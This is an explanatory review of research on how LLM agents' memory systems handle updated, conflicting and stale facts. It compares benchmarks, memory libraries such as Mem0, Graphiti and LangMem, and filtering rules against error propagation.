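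A matcher that finds more updates can produce worse results if it files some of them under the wrong key. Deng and Sinchaisri compared four language models with a hand-written rule on paraphrased messages. The models assigned the right key to at least 98.0% of the messages that needed one, while the rule did so for 80.7%. Yet 78.1% of the rule's blocks were clean, meaning they contained the current value and neither a stale value nor another person's, compared with 56.0% to 64.4% for the models. The rule never chose a wrong key, whereas the models misfiled between 13 and 93 messages, for example by confusing a meeting with a room.

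In open conversation, nobody supplies a list of attributes, and a user may not say which fact an update replaces. Deng and Sinchaisri tested models on 32 questions about changed facts from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chats with an assistant. One model created 1,025 keys for 1,198 messages and never gave an update the same key as the fact it replaced. When shown the existing keys, it matched two of the 32 updates but also made wrong merges more often. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, so a frontier model might do better, but a developer can't assume that an assistant will recognize when two messages concern the same fact.

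### The same first result, but different answers

When the questions use full names, two of Murshed's policies return the same first entry for all 468 questions, with 98.9% accuracy. Both match names in the question and put the newest entry first. One also overwrites old versions, so its ranks 2 to 5 hold entries about other subjects, while the other keeps everything, so old versions appear in those ranks.

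Murshed gave the top five entries to two language models and scored their answers. Without any entries, Qwen2.5-14B answered 8.8% of the questions correctly and GLM-4.6 answered 24.4%, so neither could answer most of the questions from what it already knew. The table shows their accuracy first without and then with the year beside each entry.

| Repair | Qwen2.5-14B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None (dense retrieval) | 55.8% → 95.9% | 61.1% → 95.7% |
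| Rerank by date | 32.9% → 95.7% | 67.7% → 94.4% |
| Overwrite by similarity threshold | 87.4% → 92.9% | 87.2% → 91.5% |
| Match names in questions only | 32.7% → 98.3% | 68.4% → 95.7% |
| Match names in both | 98.3% → 98.3% | 97.9% → 97.2% |

Without dates, Qwen answered 98.3% of the questions correctly when the old versions were removed and 32.7% when they filled the lower ranks. GLM-4.6's accuracy fell by 29.5 percentage points. The top-ranked entry was the same in both cases, so the other entries in the top five must have caused the difference. The worse policy would even score higher on Recall@5, because a store that keeps every version nearly always returns the current one among its top five results.

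Date reranking also looks much worse here, because it doubled first-rank accuracy but lowered Qwen's accuracy from 55.8% to 32.9%. The order of the entries explains much of the drop. Qwen was right 99.1% of the time when given only the current version, 85.0% when one stale version came before it, and 31.4% when the stale version came after it. Qwen tends to answer with whichever version comes last, and reranking moves the current version to the top of the list. Reversing the same five entries raised accuracy with date reranking from 32.9% to 70.3%. It changed no answers with exact-name overwriting, which leaves only one version.

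GLM-4.6 was much less sensitive to order, scoring 63.7% and 59.2% in the same two arrangements, but a single stale version still reduced its accuracy by more than a third. A developer who can't test every reader therefore has a reason to keep contamination low, even when the first result is right.

### Do dates solve the problem?

Showing the year in each entry closed the gap for Qwen and almost closed it for GLM-4.6. Dense retrieval with no other repair then reached about 96% with both readers. This makes overwriting look much less necessary if the store has reliable dates.

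Two other studies find that reader models can ignore information about which statement is newer. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) used numbered statements and told the reader model that higher numbers replace lower ones. BM25 always retrieved the newest statement, but Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy still fell from 45% to 32% as the retrieved text grew from 64 to 512 tokens.

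A further test kept the number of statements at four. For each of 74 questions, the reader model received the newest statement and three unrelated ones, and both Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen3-14B answered every question correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the obsolete version cut accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. All 50 errors across the two models gave the obsolete value.

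The updates in that test are invented and often absurd, such as one that moves the capital of France to Harare. The obsolete value is usually what the model learned in training, so its prior knowledge may make it favour the old statement. In StaleBench, both values were true at some time. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of age and familiarity. The visible order probably helps least when an update is surprising, which is also when a user is most likely to notice a mistake.

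Splitting the work into steps can help. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on the same kind of numbered statements. With the longest history, the model got 61% right when it answered directly from the top ten, and 82% when it first listed every matching statement with its number and a second step picked the highest. At that length, accuracy was the same whether a program or the model picked the highest number, so the model could compare the numbers once it had a clean list. The two methods also differed in prompt and in how randomly the model sampled its answers. On 45 LongMemEval questions with real chat dates, the two-step method showed no advantage, getting 26 right compared with 29 for answering directly.

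Dates can also be wrong. When Murshed shuffled them among the sentences, date reranking fell from 92.5% to 48.4%, about the same as no repair. Overwriting was unaffected because it ignores dates and keeps whatever arrived last. When Murshed shuffled the order of arrival instead, overwriting by exact name fell from 97.2% to 47.2%, and date reranking was unaffected.

An agent that overwrites on arrival can replace a current fact with an older one that arrives late. If Dana's assistant imports an old email archive in June and finds the contract with Northgate Bank, it will replace Helios Energy with Northgate. When the last two versions of a quarter of Murshed's facts arrived in the wrong order, overwriting by exact name fell to 72.9%. Contamination@5 stayed at zero because the store held only the wrong entry for each of those facts.

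A store can guard against this by recording two times. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes valid time, when a fact was true in the world, from transaction time, when the store recorded it. The contract's transaction time is June, but its valid time began years earlier, so a program that compares valid times will leave Helios in place. Murshed tested a similar rule that overwrites a fact only if the new sentence has a later date. The rule's score stayed at 97.2% when sentences arrived out of order but fell to 48.8% when the dates were wrong. If both dates and order are unreliable, no repair in the study recovers the current fact.

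### Overwriting or invalidating

A program can keep the old version of a fact and mark it as no longer valid instead of deleting it. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes MemStrata, a system that retires old facts with a fixed rule and keeps the period in which each was valid, so that an agent can answer questions about the past. Dana's assistant could still say who the employer was in January.

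Invalidation takes more space than overwriting but doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. In StaleBench, with a matcher that knew every subject's short forms, both methods reached 97.2% first-rank accuracy and zero contamination@5, though invalidation kept 995 entries instead of 467. With the similarity threshold, invalidation did slightly worse than overwriting, 82.1% against 85.9%, because it wrongly marked some current facts as invalid. But a developer can reverse a wrong mark because the fact is still stored, whereas a wrong overwrite deletes it. Invalidation does not satisfy a user's request to erase something, and a store that never deletes anything also needs some rule for what to forget.

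Neither method should run when nobody knows which version is right. *MoM* (2026) tests 140 cases in which two reports give different locations for an object, with no sign of which is newer or more reliable, and a later check shows which is right. A store that keeps only the last write records one location as certain and is right half the time. A system that kept both reports and marked them as contested flagged the conflict every time and answered 97.9% of the questions correctly after the check. An unprocessed record of all the reports also revealed the conflict, but the reader used the check correctly only 57.1% of the time.

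### What four memory systems did

Murshed also tested three existing memory systems and a reimplementation of a published method called ERASE on 150 of the test facts. Each used either Qwen2.5-14B or GLM-4.6 to manage the store. Only Qwen2.5-14B answered the questions, without dates. This is the narrowest evidence in the study because it covers few facts and a single reader. In the table, first-rank accuracy and contamination@5 depend on the content of the retrieved text, and the last column repeats the reader test with short names.

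| System | Current version first | Contamination@5 | Correct answers | Correct, short names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 0.1.118 (Qwen) | 57.3% | 59.3% | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Mem0 2.0.11 (Qwen) | 48.0% | 94.7% | 62.7% | 58.0% |
| Graphiti, default search (Qwen) | 34.7% | 94.7% | 59.3% | 43.3% |
| Graphiti, valid facts first (Qwen) | 83.3% | 12.0% | 89.3% | 77.3% |
| LangMem (Qwen) | 77.3% | 17.3% | 83.3% | 60.0% |
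| LangMem (GLM-4.6) | 14.7% | 75.3% | 61.3% | 41.3% |
| ERASE (Qwen) | 86.0% | 10.0% | 86.7% | 80.7% |
| ERASE (GLM-4.6) | 95.3% | 6.0% | 98.0% | 81.3% |
| Dense retrieval, no repair | 46.0% | 97.3% | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| Names matched in both | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% | 92.0% |

In the older release of Mem0, an open-source memory library, a model decides whether each new fact should add, update or delete an entry. The model made 149 updates and 31 deletions, but many updates changed only an entry's label and left the old text in place. First-rank accuracy was 91.3% when scored by label, but the text was current for only 57.3% of questions. With GLM-4.6 and a modified prompt, the updates did rewrite the text, and both scores were 79.3%.

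According to *Open Source*, Mem0's upgrade guide for developers, the newer release stores each new fact beside the old one without replacing it, and the search is supposed to rank the current one first. Mem0 turned Murshed's 329 sentences into 857 entries, and 94.7% of the top-five result sets contained both a current and a stale value.

Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) defends the switch to adding new facts without overwriting old ones, on the grounds that overwriting sometimes erased important details and that knowing a user moved from New York to San Francisco is more useful than knowing only the present city. The company reports that scores on LongMemEval's questions about changed facts rose from 79.5 to 93.6. These figures come from its paid platform, which has features that the open-source version lacks, and the same upgrade changed the search method,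 so they don't show that keeping old facts caused the improvement. On resolving contradictions, the company reports scores of only 35.7 out of 100 for histories of one million tokens and 32.5 for ten million.

Graphiti stores facts as links in a graph and marks a link as invalid when a new fact contradicts it. It did so for 157 of the 179 updates, but its default search ignores the marks and returns invalid links among the valid ones. Putting the valid links first raised the share of correct answers from 59.3% to 89.3% without extra model calls. In the *MoM* test, by contrast, Graphiti invalidated links too readily, keeping both conflicting reports valid in only 10.7% of cases.

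LangChain's LangMem has a model rewrite the stored entries that resemble a new fact. This worked fairly well with Qwen, but the larger GLM-4.6 merged versions of a fact into career histories, such as a list of a racer's teams with years. About a quarter of the top entries included years after 2020, which the model must have added from its own knowledge, since the test sentences stop at 2020. The histories were often accurate, but the reader model gave the expected answer only 61.3% of the time.

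ERASE retrieves the five stored facts nearest to a new one and has a model keep, rewrite or delete each. With GLM-4.6, it scored 98.0%, the best of the four systems. With Qwen, it deleted facts about people whom the new sentence didn't mention, and for 13.3% of the questions no version of the fact appeared among the results. With either model, it did worse when names were shortened, because a sentence about "Ebrard" may not retrieve the entry about "Marcelo Ebrard" that it should replace.

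Simple name matching beat all four systems on these facts without using a language model, but it also benefited most from having nearly one fact per subject. More generally, a developer can conclude little from the existence of a feature. Mem0's update feature disappeared between releases, and Graphiti's invalidation had almost no effect until the search used it.

### Agents that rewrite their own notes

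An agent can avoid similarity search by keeping one short set of notes that it rewrites after each session. Patel tested this with 78 LongMemEval questions about changed facts. The agent had 300 characters for its notes and never saw the earlier conversations again.

GPT-5.4 answered 92% of the questions correctly with the conversations in its context and 77% from its notes. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini fell from 82% to 63%. The model often failed to keep the current value in its notes. For example, when asked where a friend called Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her. There was no search, so no stale entry outranked a current one.

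Longer histories made this worse. When Patel increased the number of sessions from about two to 48, almost all of them irrelevant to the question, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 68% to 28%. Raising the limit on notes to about 7,150 characters left accuracy at 28%. This comparison used only 25 questions, and the larger notes corrected four answers but made four others wrong. The result suggests that the difficulty is deciding what to keep, and that more space doesn't make this easier.

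Patel also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to keep its notes current by rewarding it whenever it answered with the latest value. The training used invented conversations, but accuracy on the real ones rose from 9.0% to 16.7%, or from 7 to 13 of the 78 questions. The six additional correct answers came from a single training run and could be partly due to chance. By the end the model was solving nearly all the invented conversations, so harder ones might have taught it more.

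## What do models do with contradictory entries in their context?

When the search returns the entries about both Northgate Bank and Helios Energy, the model still has to choose between them. In StaleBench, a single undated stale version caused many wrong answers. Other experiments give models hundreds of versions of the same value, or changes that the user never states outright.

### Hundreds of values for the same key

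*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested proactive interference by giving models a stream of pairs such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: plunger". The stream had 46 categories, called keys. Each key received between 3 and 400 values, with the updates to different keys shuffled together. The model then had to give the last value of every key. The prompt listed the keys to track both before and after the stream.

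Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Nearly all the mid-sized models went from perfect accuracy to zero by 400 updates per key, while the largest declined more slowly. At first, most wrong answers were values from just before the last one. As updates accumulated, models gave much older values, and eventually values that had never appeared. Longer values also lowered accuracy, and with 20 updates per key, every model fell below 40% when each value was ten words long instead of one.

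A stream with more updates is also longer, so Wang and Sun ran a test that kept the length fixed and varied only the number of keys in the question. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when it had to report the values of two keys and scored below 5% when it had to report all 46. Length alone can't explain the failures. But the test doesn't isolate interference, because each key had as many old values in both cases and giving 46 answers is a larger task than giving two. The result suggests that agents should look up facts a few at a time.

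Telling the model to disregard all previous updates to a key hardly helped. Accuracy changed by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and the errors then clustered around the values just before the instruction. A fake task boundary worked better. Wang and Sun inserted an invented exchange in which the user asks for the current values, the assistant answers, and the user announces a new batch. With this exchange in its context, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it otherwise did after 30 to 45. But the boundary makes the model discount everything before it, so this method doesn't suit an agent that still needs some older facts. Changing the model itself might be more selective, but Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, has tested this only on a tiny network with 793,000 parameters.

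Wang and Sun finished their tests in May 2025, but newer models still have the problem. GPT-6 Luna also became less accurate in Zhu and colleagues' full-history test once a fact had 30 versions, although that test contained far more irrelevant text than Wang and Sun's.

### The first value and the last

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models the same kind of stream and asked for either the first or the last value of each key. When each key appeared three times, the models averaged 94% on both questions. At 300 appearances, they recalled 25% of the first values but only 3% of the last ones. If the decline from 94% to 3% were log-linear, accuracy on last values would fall about 14 points each time the number of appearances doubled.

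All 39 models did better on first values over the whole range. In comparable experiments on people, newer material usually interferes with memory of older material more than the reverse. The table gives scores for a few models. Each score combines accuracy at all the levels tested, and the maximum is about 188.

| Model | First value | Last value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 178.4 | 170.3 |
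| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162.5 | 123.6 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| o3 | 185.8 | 76.0 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly the same on both questions, so a large gap isn't inevitable. The other individual scores need some caution. o1 and o4-mini have the same very low score for last values, and one small Llama model recalled none of the first values at the lightest load but 76% at the heaviest. Oddities like these may come from the test's set-up rather than from memory. The gap runs in the same direction in all 39 models, so its direction is much more certain than the ranking.

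The systems that Lee and colleagues tested did better on the latest values than on earlier ones, but those earlier values could lie anywhere in the history. Chattaraj and Raj asked for the very first value, which may have a special advantage. In a transformer, the usual design of language model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the earliest text can influence everything that follows. Chattaraj and Raj suggest this explanation but didn't look inside any model to check it.

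The two studies of streams disagree on whether larger models cope better. Wang and Sun found that they do, while a newer study by Chattaraj and Raj found that size predicts recall of first values but not of last ones. That negative result is weak, though, because the study used estimated sizes for commercial models and listed GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano at the same 2.5 trillion parameters.

In more than 97% of the errors in the newer study, the model expressed no doubt. In nearly half of them, it gave no value for the key, so a user could see that something was missing. The more dangerous errors, in which the model gave an earlier value of the right key, look just like correct answers and made up 56% of the mistakes about last values. Invented values made up under 1% of errors, far less than Wang and Sun's results at high loads would suggest.

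### Changes that nobody announces

The conflict in these streams is obvious because the same key reappears with a new value. People often report changes less directly. Suppose a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day and asks for advice on gear. Months later, they mention that they broke a leg playing basketball and ask how to recover. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should no longer plan a ride to work.

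*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit conflict, in which a later remark, combined with common knowledge, rules out something the agent believed without any message saying so openly. Its benchmark, released in May 2026, embeds 400 such cases in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In some cases the earlier and later remarks concern the same attribute, as when a user who lived in Seattle signs a lease and sets up utilities in Portland. In others, like the broken leg, a change in one attribute undermines what the agent believed about another.

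The benchmark has three questions for each case. For the cyclist, the direct question is whether the user still cycles to work, and the model should recognise that the injury has changed this. The loaded question is a request for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", and the model should challenge the premise. The practical question is a request for this week's commute plan that mentions neither the bicycle nor the leg, and the model should suggest another way to travel. The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers to each type of question, in that order.

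| Model or memory system | Same attribute | Linked attributes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 30 / 71 | 69 / 14 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 4 / 39 | 42 / 3.5 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 2 / 29 | 9 / 2 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 / 0 / 11 | 9.5 / 0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem, with GPT-4o mini | 52.5 / 1 / 23.5 | 21.5 / 0.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem, with GPT-4o mini | 91 / 78 / 32 | 89 / 75 / 43 | 68.0 |

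Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without a memory system, recognised 92% of the changes to a single attribute when asked directly. When the question was based on the old state, the model objected only 30% of the time. Recognising that a fact has changed evidently doesn't ensure that a model will use the new information. These scores date from spring 2026, so they are a poor guide to the newest models' abilities.

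The memory system LightMem often failed both to answer questions correctly and to update old entries. Its search found the new remark for 77.5% of the direct and loaded questions, but even when it did, the reader failed on 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the loaded ones. When LightMem stored the new remark, it looked up similar entries, which included the old one in 60.5% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

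CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, makes that check more thorough. When a new session arrives, a language model considers which stored beliefs the session might affect, including those about other parts of the user's life, so a leg injury leads it to examine travel routines. It then marks each belief as still valid, stale, replaced or unknown, and the reader model may rely only on the valid ones. CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with the largest gains on loaded questions, but still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on practical questions. The same team designed the prototype and the benchmark, so a test on another team's cases would be more convincing.

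The broken leg makes the memory of the user's cycling habit stale only until the leg heals. An assistant that permanently replaced the habit would still be recommending the bus a year later, so it would do better to suspend the habit and ask again after a few months. Other cases rest on weaker inferences. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat, and the model is expected to conclude that the user has moved. The user could also be on holiday, so a model that declines to draw such a conclusion isn't always making a mistake.

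### Finding the evidence and applying the rule

When a conflict is explicit and the rule for resolving it is known, a model can still fail to find the relevant statements, or find them and choose the wrong one. Reddy and Challaram's two-step method, described earlier, helps to distinguish these failures. Averaged over all four history lengths, GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 67.2% when it answered directly, 76.0% when it did both steps itself, and 78.0% when a program did the second step.

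So only 2.0 of the 10.8 points came from having a program apply the rule. On the 205 questions where the list held at least two candidates, the program was right 95.6% of the time and the model 89.8%. The model mainly has trouble deciding which statements are about the question while also working out the answer.

The two-step method did not help on LongMemEval because it returns the newest value, and some questions need a different answer. Direct answering got five such questions right that the two-step method got wrong. Three needed a yes or no, one needed the previous status, and one needed facts combined over a period. The two-step method got two other questions right that direct answering got wrong, so the overall difference could easily be chance, but the five losses show that an agent must work out what a question is asking before it applies "latest wins".

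The numbered statements in this test come from MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark whose conflict questions are supposed to measure "selective forgetting". In published results on its longest list, the best retrieval or memory system correctly answered 54% of the questions that need one fact, and none of 22 systems exceeded 7% on questions that need a chain of facts.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, tested how much of this a plain rule can solve. They wrote a program, with no language model, that recognises 35 sentence patterns, keeps the last value for each subject and relation, and follows links from one fact to the next. It scored 80.25% on the 800 questions overall and 94.0% on those that need one fact. They developed it on one of the four lists of facts, and it scored 74.5% on the other three. The benchmark's single-fact questions therefore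 mostly test whether a system keeps track of the latest value.

On the chain questions, the official answer in 67 of the program's 158 failures depends on a statement that a later one had overwritten. One question asks for the capital of the country where Rogério Ceni's sport began, and the list gives that country as India. Statement 158 gives the capital of India as New Delhi, and statement 341 changes it to Grosseto. The official answer is New Delhi, although the instructions tell the model to use the newest fact.

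Such questions make up about a third of the chain questions on the longest list, so a system that obeyed the instructions perfectly could score only about 66% there. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 84.7% of the questions that the program solved but only 10.4% of the other 67. The 10.4% is partly what we should expect from a model that follows the rule.

These flaws don't account for all the errors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also ran an agent that uses BM25 search and GPT-4o mini. For 496 of the 800 questions, the search returned every statement that the program had used, but the agent answered only 262 of those questions correctly.

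### When the latest statement shouldn't win

The "latest wins" rule suits facts that have one value at a time and that the user reports truthfully. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on updates to such facts and on two situations in which the rule fails. In one, a later false statement contradicts a fact that can't change, such as the user's birthplace. In the other, both statements are true under different conditions, as when someone drinks coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. The histories belong to 12 simulated users and average about 204,000 tokens each. The table gives the share of correct answers.

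| Memory system | Genuine updates | Later false statements | Different conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 37.9% | 43.8% | 84.5% |
| Letta | 39.6% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| A-Mem | 36.0% | 26.4% | 71.2% |
| Mem0 | 12.2% | 19.4% | 76.7% |
| Memobase | 40.6% | 41.7% | 24.3% |
| LangMem | 49.7% | 19.4% | 15.6% |

LangMem was the best at updates but the worst at conditions, perhaps because a system that readily merges new information into old can treat the evening milk as a replacement for the morning coffee. LangMem's search put the right entry in the top three for 78.4% of the update questions, but the system answered only 49.7% of them correctly, so many of its errors arose after retrieval.

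The results for false statements are harder to interpret. A birthplace can't change, so a different second answer could be a correction but not an update. If Dana says "I was born in Lyon" in January and "I was born in Dijon" in June, the June statement may be the true one. The benchmark counts the first as correct because it matches the simulated user's profile. A real assistant has no such profile and would do better to ask the user which statement is true.

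Counting also requires keeping old entries. Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, tried removing superseded passages from search results before passing them to the model. On 78 LongMemEval questions about changed facts, this cut the share of outdated answers from 23.6% to 10.9%, but accuracy also fell from 69.2% to 65.4%. On all 500 questions, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 45.6%. It fell most on questions that combine several facts, such as how many films the user has watched, because each new film looks like an update to the last. When a classifier decided from the question whether to remove anything, accuracy recovered to 51.8%, and the agent still gave fewer outdated answers than with no removal.

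### Conflicts with no right answer

Sometimes the memory store doesn't contain enough information to settle a contradiction. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 541 such cases for a benchmark called TANGLE. In some, a preference depends on something the question leaves out. For instance, the best way to reach a man called Greg about work depends on whether he is on deployment. Others involve habits that keep changing, like a sleep schedule that someone adopts, drops and tries again. In the rest, sources disagree, as when a written policy sets one procedure for an insurance claim but somebody has verbally allowed another.

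Since no single answer is right, two language models graded the replies. They gave up to 4 points for each of five criteria: noticing the conflict, explaining it, matching confidence to the evidence, asking for the missing information and staying faithful to the entries. The five models tested included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even with all the relevant entries in its context, the best model scored below 15 out of 20.

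Every model was weakest at asking for missing information. On changing habits, the replies averaged about 3.5 for faithfulness but only 0.7 for asking and between 0.65 and 1.03 for confidence. The models described the history accurately, then gave advice as though the present phase would last.

Simple rules didn't solve the problem. Choosing the latest habit ignores that it will probably change again. Choosing the preference that most entries support produced a tie in 28% of the relevant cases. A program that looked for opposing words found only 18% of the conflicts. The grading gives higher scores to replies that keep options open, so rules that always pick one value were bound to score badly. A user in a hurry might still prefer those rules' answers.

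Yang and colleagues instead had the model choose an action before writing its reply. It could commit to an answer, make the answer conditional, ask a question, verify a claim, defer, or propose a trial that the user can easily reverse. This improved the match between confidence and evidence in all three models they tried. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies became less complete, so its overall gain was small.

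A model can't respond to a conflict if the memory store has lost one side of it. A model that receives only the written insurance policy, for example, has no reason to doubt it. When memory systems built their own entries from the conversations, Letta kept the complete conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-Mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%.

### Keeping both claims until something settles them

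Qin and Lu built the memory system described earlier, which held two conflicting location reports open until a later check. A language model classifies how each new statement relates to the stored value. The statement may replace the value, stand beside it as an unresolved alternative, show that it was wrong, withdraw it without giving another, or settle an open conflict. The system keeps every old value and links it to the one that replaced it.

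These links also let the agent undo mistakes. Suppose the store lists a client's budget as $30,000, then records an increase to $50,000. A week later the user says the $50,000 was an error but doesn't repeat the old figure. The system follows the link back and restores $30,000. In 140 tests of this kind, the system recovered the earlier value whenever it had stored the mistaken one, but never when it deleted replaced values. A plain record of everything did nearly as well, recovering 92.0% of earlier values even with 32 unrelated events in between.

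Working out the current value as each entry arrives helps more if a fact changes repeatedly. Qin and Lu moved an object in a simulated household up to eight times, mixed reports of those moves with reports about four other objects, and asked the reader, a small model called Qwen3-4B, where the object was now. The search nearly always found the relevant reports, so the differences in the table come from how the reports were presented to the reader.

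| Changes of location | Current value stored on arrival | Ten reports, ranked by similarity | Same, with arrival numbers | Object's reports in order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 72.9% | 97.9% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 42.9% | 80.0% | 98.6% |
| 8 | 100% | 25.0% | 64.3% | 94.3% |

Numbering the reports helped, but putting them in order helped much more. The last column is an ideal case, because the reader received only the reports about the right object. Still, sorting retrieved entries from oldest to newest takes almost no effort, and a developer could try it before building a system that tracks every replacement.

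In ordinary conversation, the system again struggles to match an update to the fact it replaces. On the 78 LongMemEval questions, answering from values settled as messages arrived was 52.6% accurate and gave outdated answers 33.3% of the time. Searching the original messages did better on both measures. The small model often missed updates that users mentioned in passing. A larger model with 35 billion parameters caught more of them and raised accuracy to 61.5%, but it stored 20,141 facts under 18,050 keys, so updates rarely replaced an old value.

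## How do an agent's own mistakes build up in its memory?

An agent that logs its past tasks also stores its own mistakes. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to check a change to a project. The agent uses a command that runs only the quick tests, sees no failures and records the attempt as a success. When a similar request arrives, the agent retrieves this record as an example, runs the same command and stores a second record. On the third request, it finds two examples that agree, both containing the same mistake.

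How far the damage spreads depends on how readily the agent copies. Suppose it reads one past attempt per task, and fails 10% of the time when that attempt was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. If it stores everything, the share of wrong entries drifts towards its own failure rate, x, so in the long run

x = 0.1 × (1 − x) + 0.8 × x

which gives x = 1/3. The agent ends up failing more than three times as often as it would with a clean store, even if the store was clean at the start. A filter that keeps out only half of the failed attempts brings the rate down to about 16%, because it acts each time the agent goes round the loop.

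### Which attempts should an agent store?

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this loop in three agents, mostly using GPT-4o mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records, AgentDriver plans a car's path for the next few seconds, and the CIC-IoT Agent identifies the type of attack from features of network traffic. For each task, EHRAgent reads four past attempts, AgentDriver reads one, and the CIC-IoT Agent reads three. Each agent started with 100 or 180 example records and then did between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks.

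The researchers compared four rules for adding entries. A fixed store adds nothing, and "add all" stores every attempt. A coarse filter stores the attempts that a language model approves, while a strict filter stores those that match the known correct answer. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right, with the final number of entries in brackets.

| Rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
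|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed store | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Add all | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Coarse filter | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Strict filter | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

EHRAgent and AgentDriver performed worse when they stored every attempt than when they added nothing to memory. The strict filter more than doubled EHRAgent's accuracy and raised AgentDriver's success rate by ten percentage points. The CIC-IoT Agent's results hardly differed except under the strict filter.

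Store size explains little of the difference in results. AgentDriver ended with almost the same number of entries under the coarse and strict filters, but its success rate was 14 percentage points higher under the strict one. The strict stores were six to ten times as large as the fixed ones and gave better results for all three agents.

Even a poor filter can improve accuracy, though it doesn't always. EHRAgent's coarse filter was only the model's own signal that it had finished the task, but it raised accuracy from 13.0% to 31.4%. At that rate the agent got about 750 of its 2,392 tasks right, so more than half of the 1,881 entries in its memory must have held wrong answers. It still did far better with them than with 100 correct records alone, probably because a larger store more often contains a task very similar to the new one. AgentDriver's coarse filter was a language model that judged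 each path, and the agent did worse with it than when it added nothing to memory.

### Do agents really copy their examples?

Xiong and colleagues call the tendency behind the loop "experience-following". When a retrieved task closely resembles the new one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. They measured output similarity with a code plagiarism detector for EHRAgent's programs and by distance for AgentDriver's paths. Output similarity rose with input similarity in all three agents. AgentDriver showed the same pattern with both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

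This correlation alone doesn't prove copying. Similar tasks tend to have similar right answers, so two good programs would look alike even if the agent ignored its examples. The researchers also plotted running averages, and two averages that both rise as the store grows will correlate whatever the cause.

In another, more convincing test, they replaced the stored paths in each AgentDriver task's retrieved examples with the correct ones. Performance improved immediately, so errors in the examples had been causing failures. Under add-all and the coarse filter, the gap between performance with stored paths and with correct paths widened as the run went on. This is error propagation, in which wrong attempts lead to more wrong attempts and the agent stores those too. Under the strict filter, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own stored paths than with the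 correct ones.

When the paths were correct, the add-all and coarse stores gave similar results, even though one held nearly twice as many entries as the other.

The strict filter relied on having the right answer to every task, which a deployed agent lacks. The researchers present the filter as a stand-in for a human who checks each attempt. A coding agent can come closer to this kind of check than most agents because it can run tests, but the agent that ran only the quick tests saw no failures either.

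### Deleting entries that lead to failures

An agent can also judge an entry after storing it, by how well it does on the tasks for which it retrieves that entry. Xiong and colleagues tested two deletion rules. A frequency rule removes entries that the search has returned at most once, or not at all, in the last 200 or 300 tasks. A track-record rule gives each entry a score

u = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / m

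where m is the number of tasks for which the agent retrieved the entry, and each r is 1 if the agent got that task right and 0 if it didn't. (AgentDriver uses the error in its path instead.) After about five retrievals, EHRAgent deletes the entry if u is 0.7 or lower under the strict filter. The paper's formula for combining the rules would delete only entries that fail both tests, but the resulting stores are smaller than with either rule alone, so failing one test was evidently enough.

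| Filter and deletion rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, no deletion | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Strict, frequency | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Strict, track record | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Strict, both | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |
| Coarse, no deletion | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
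| Coarse, frequency | 30.3% (379) | 36.4% (426) | 59.6% (163) |
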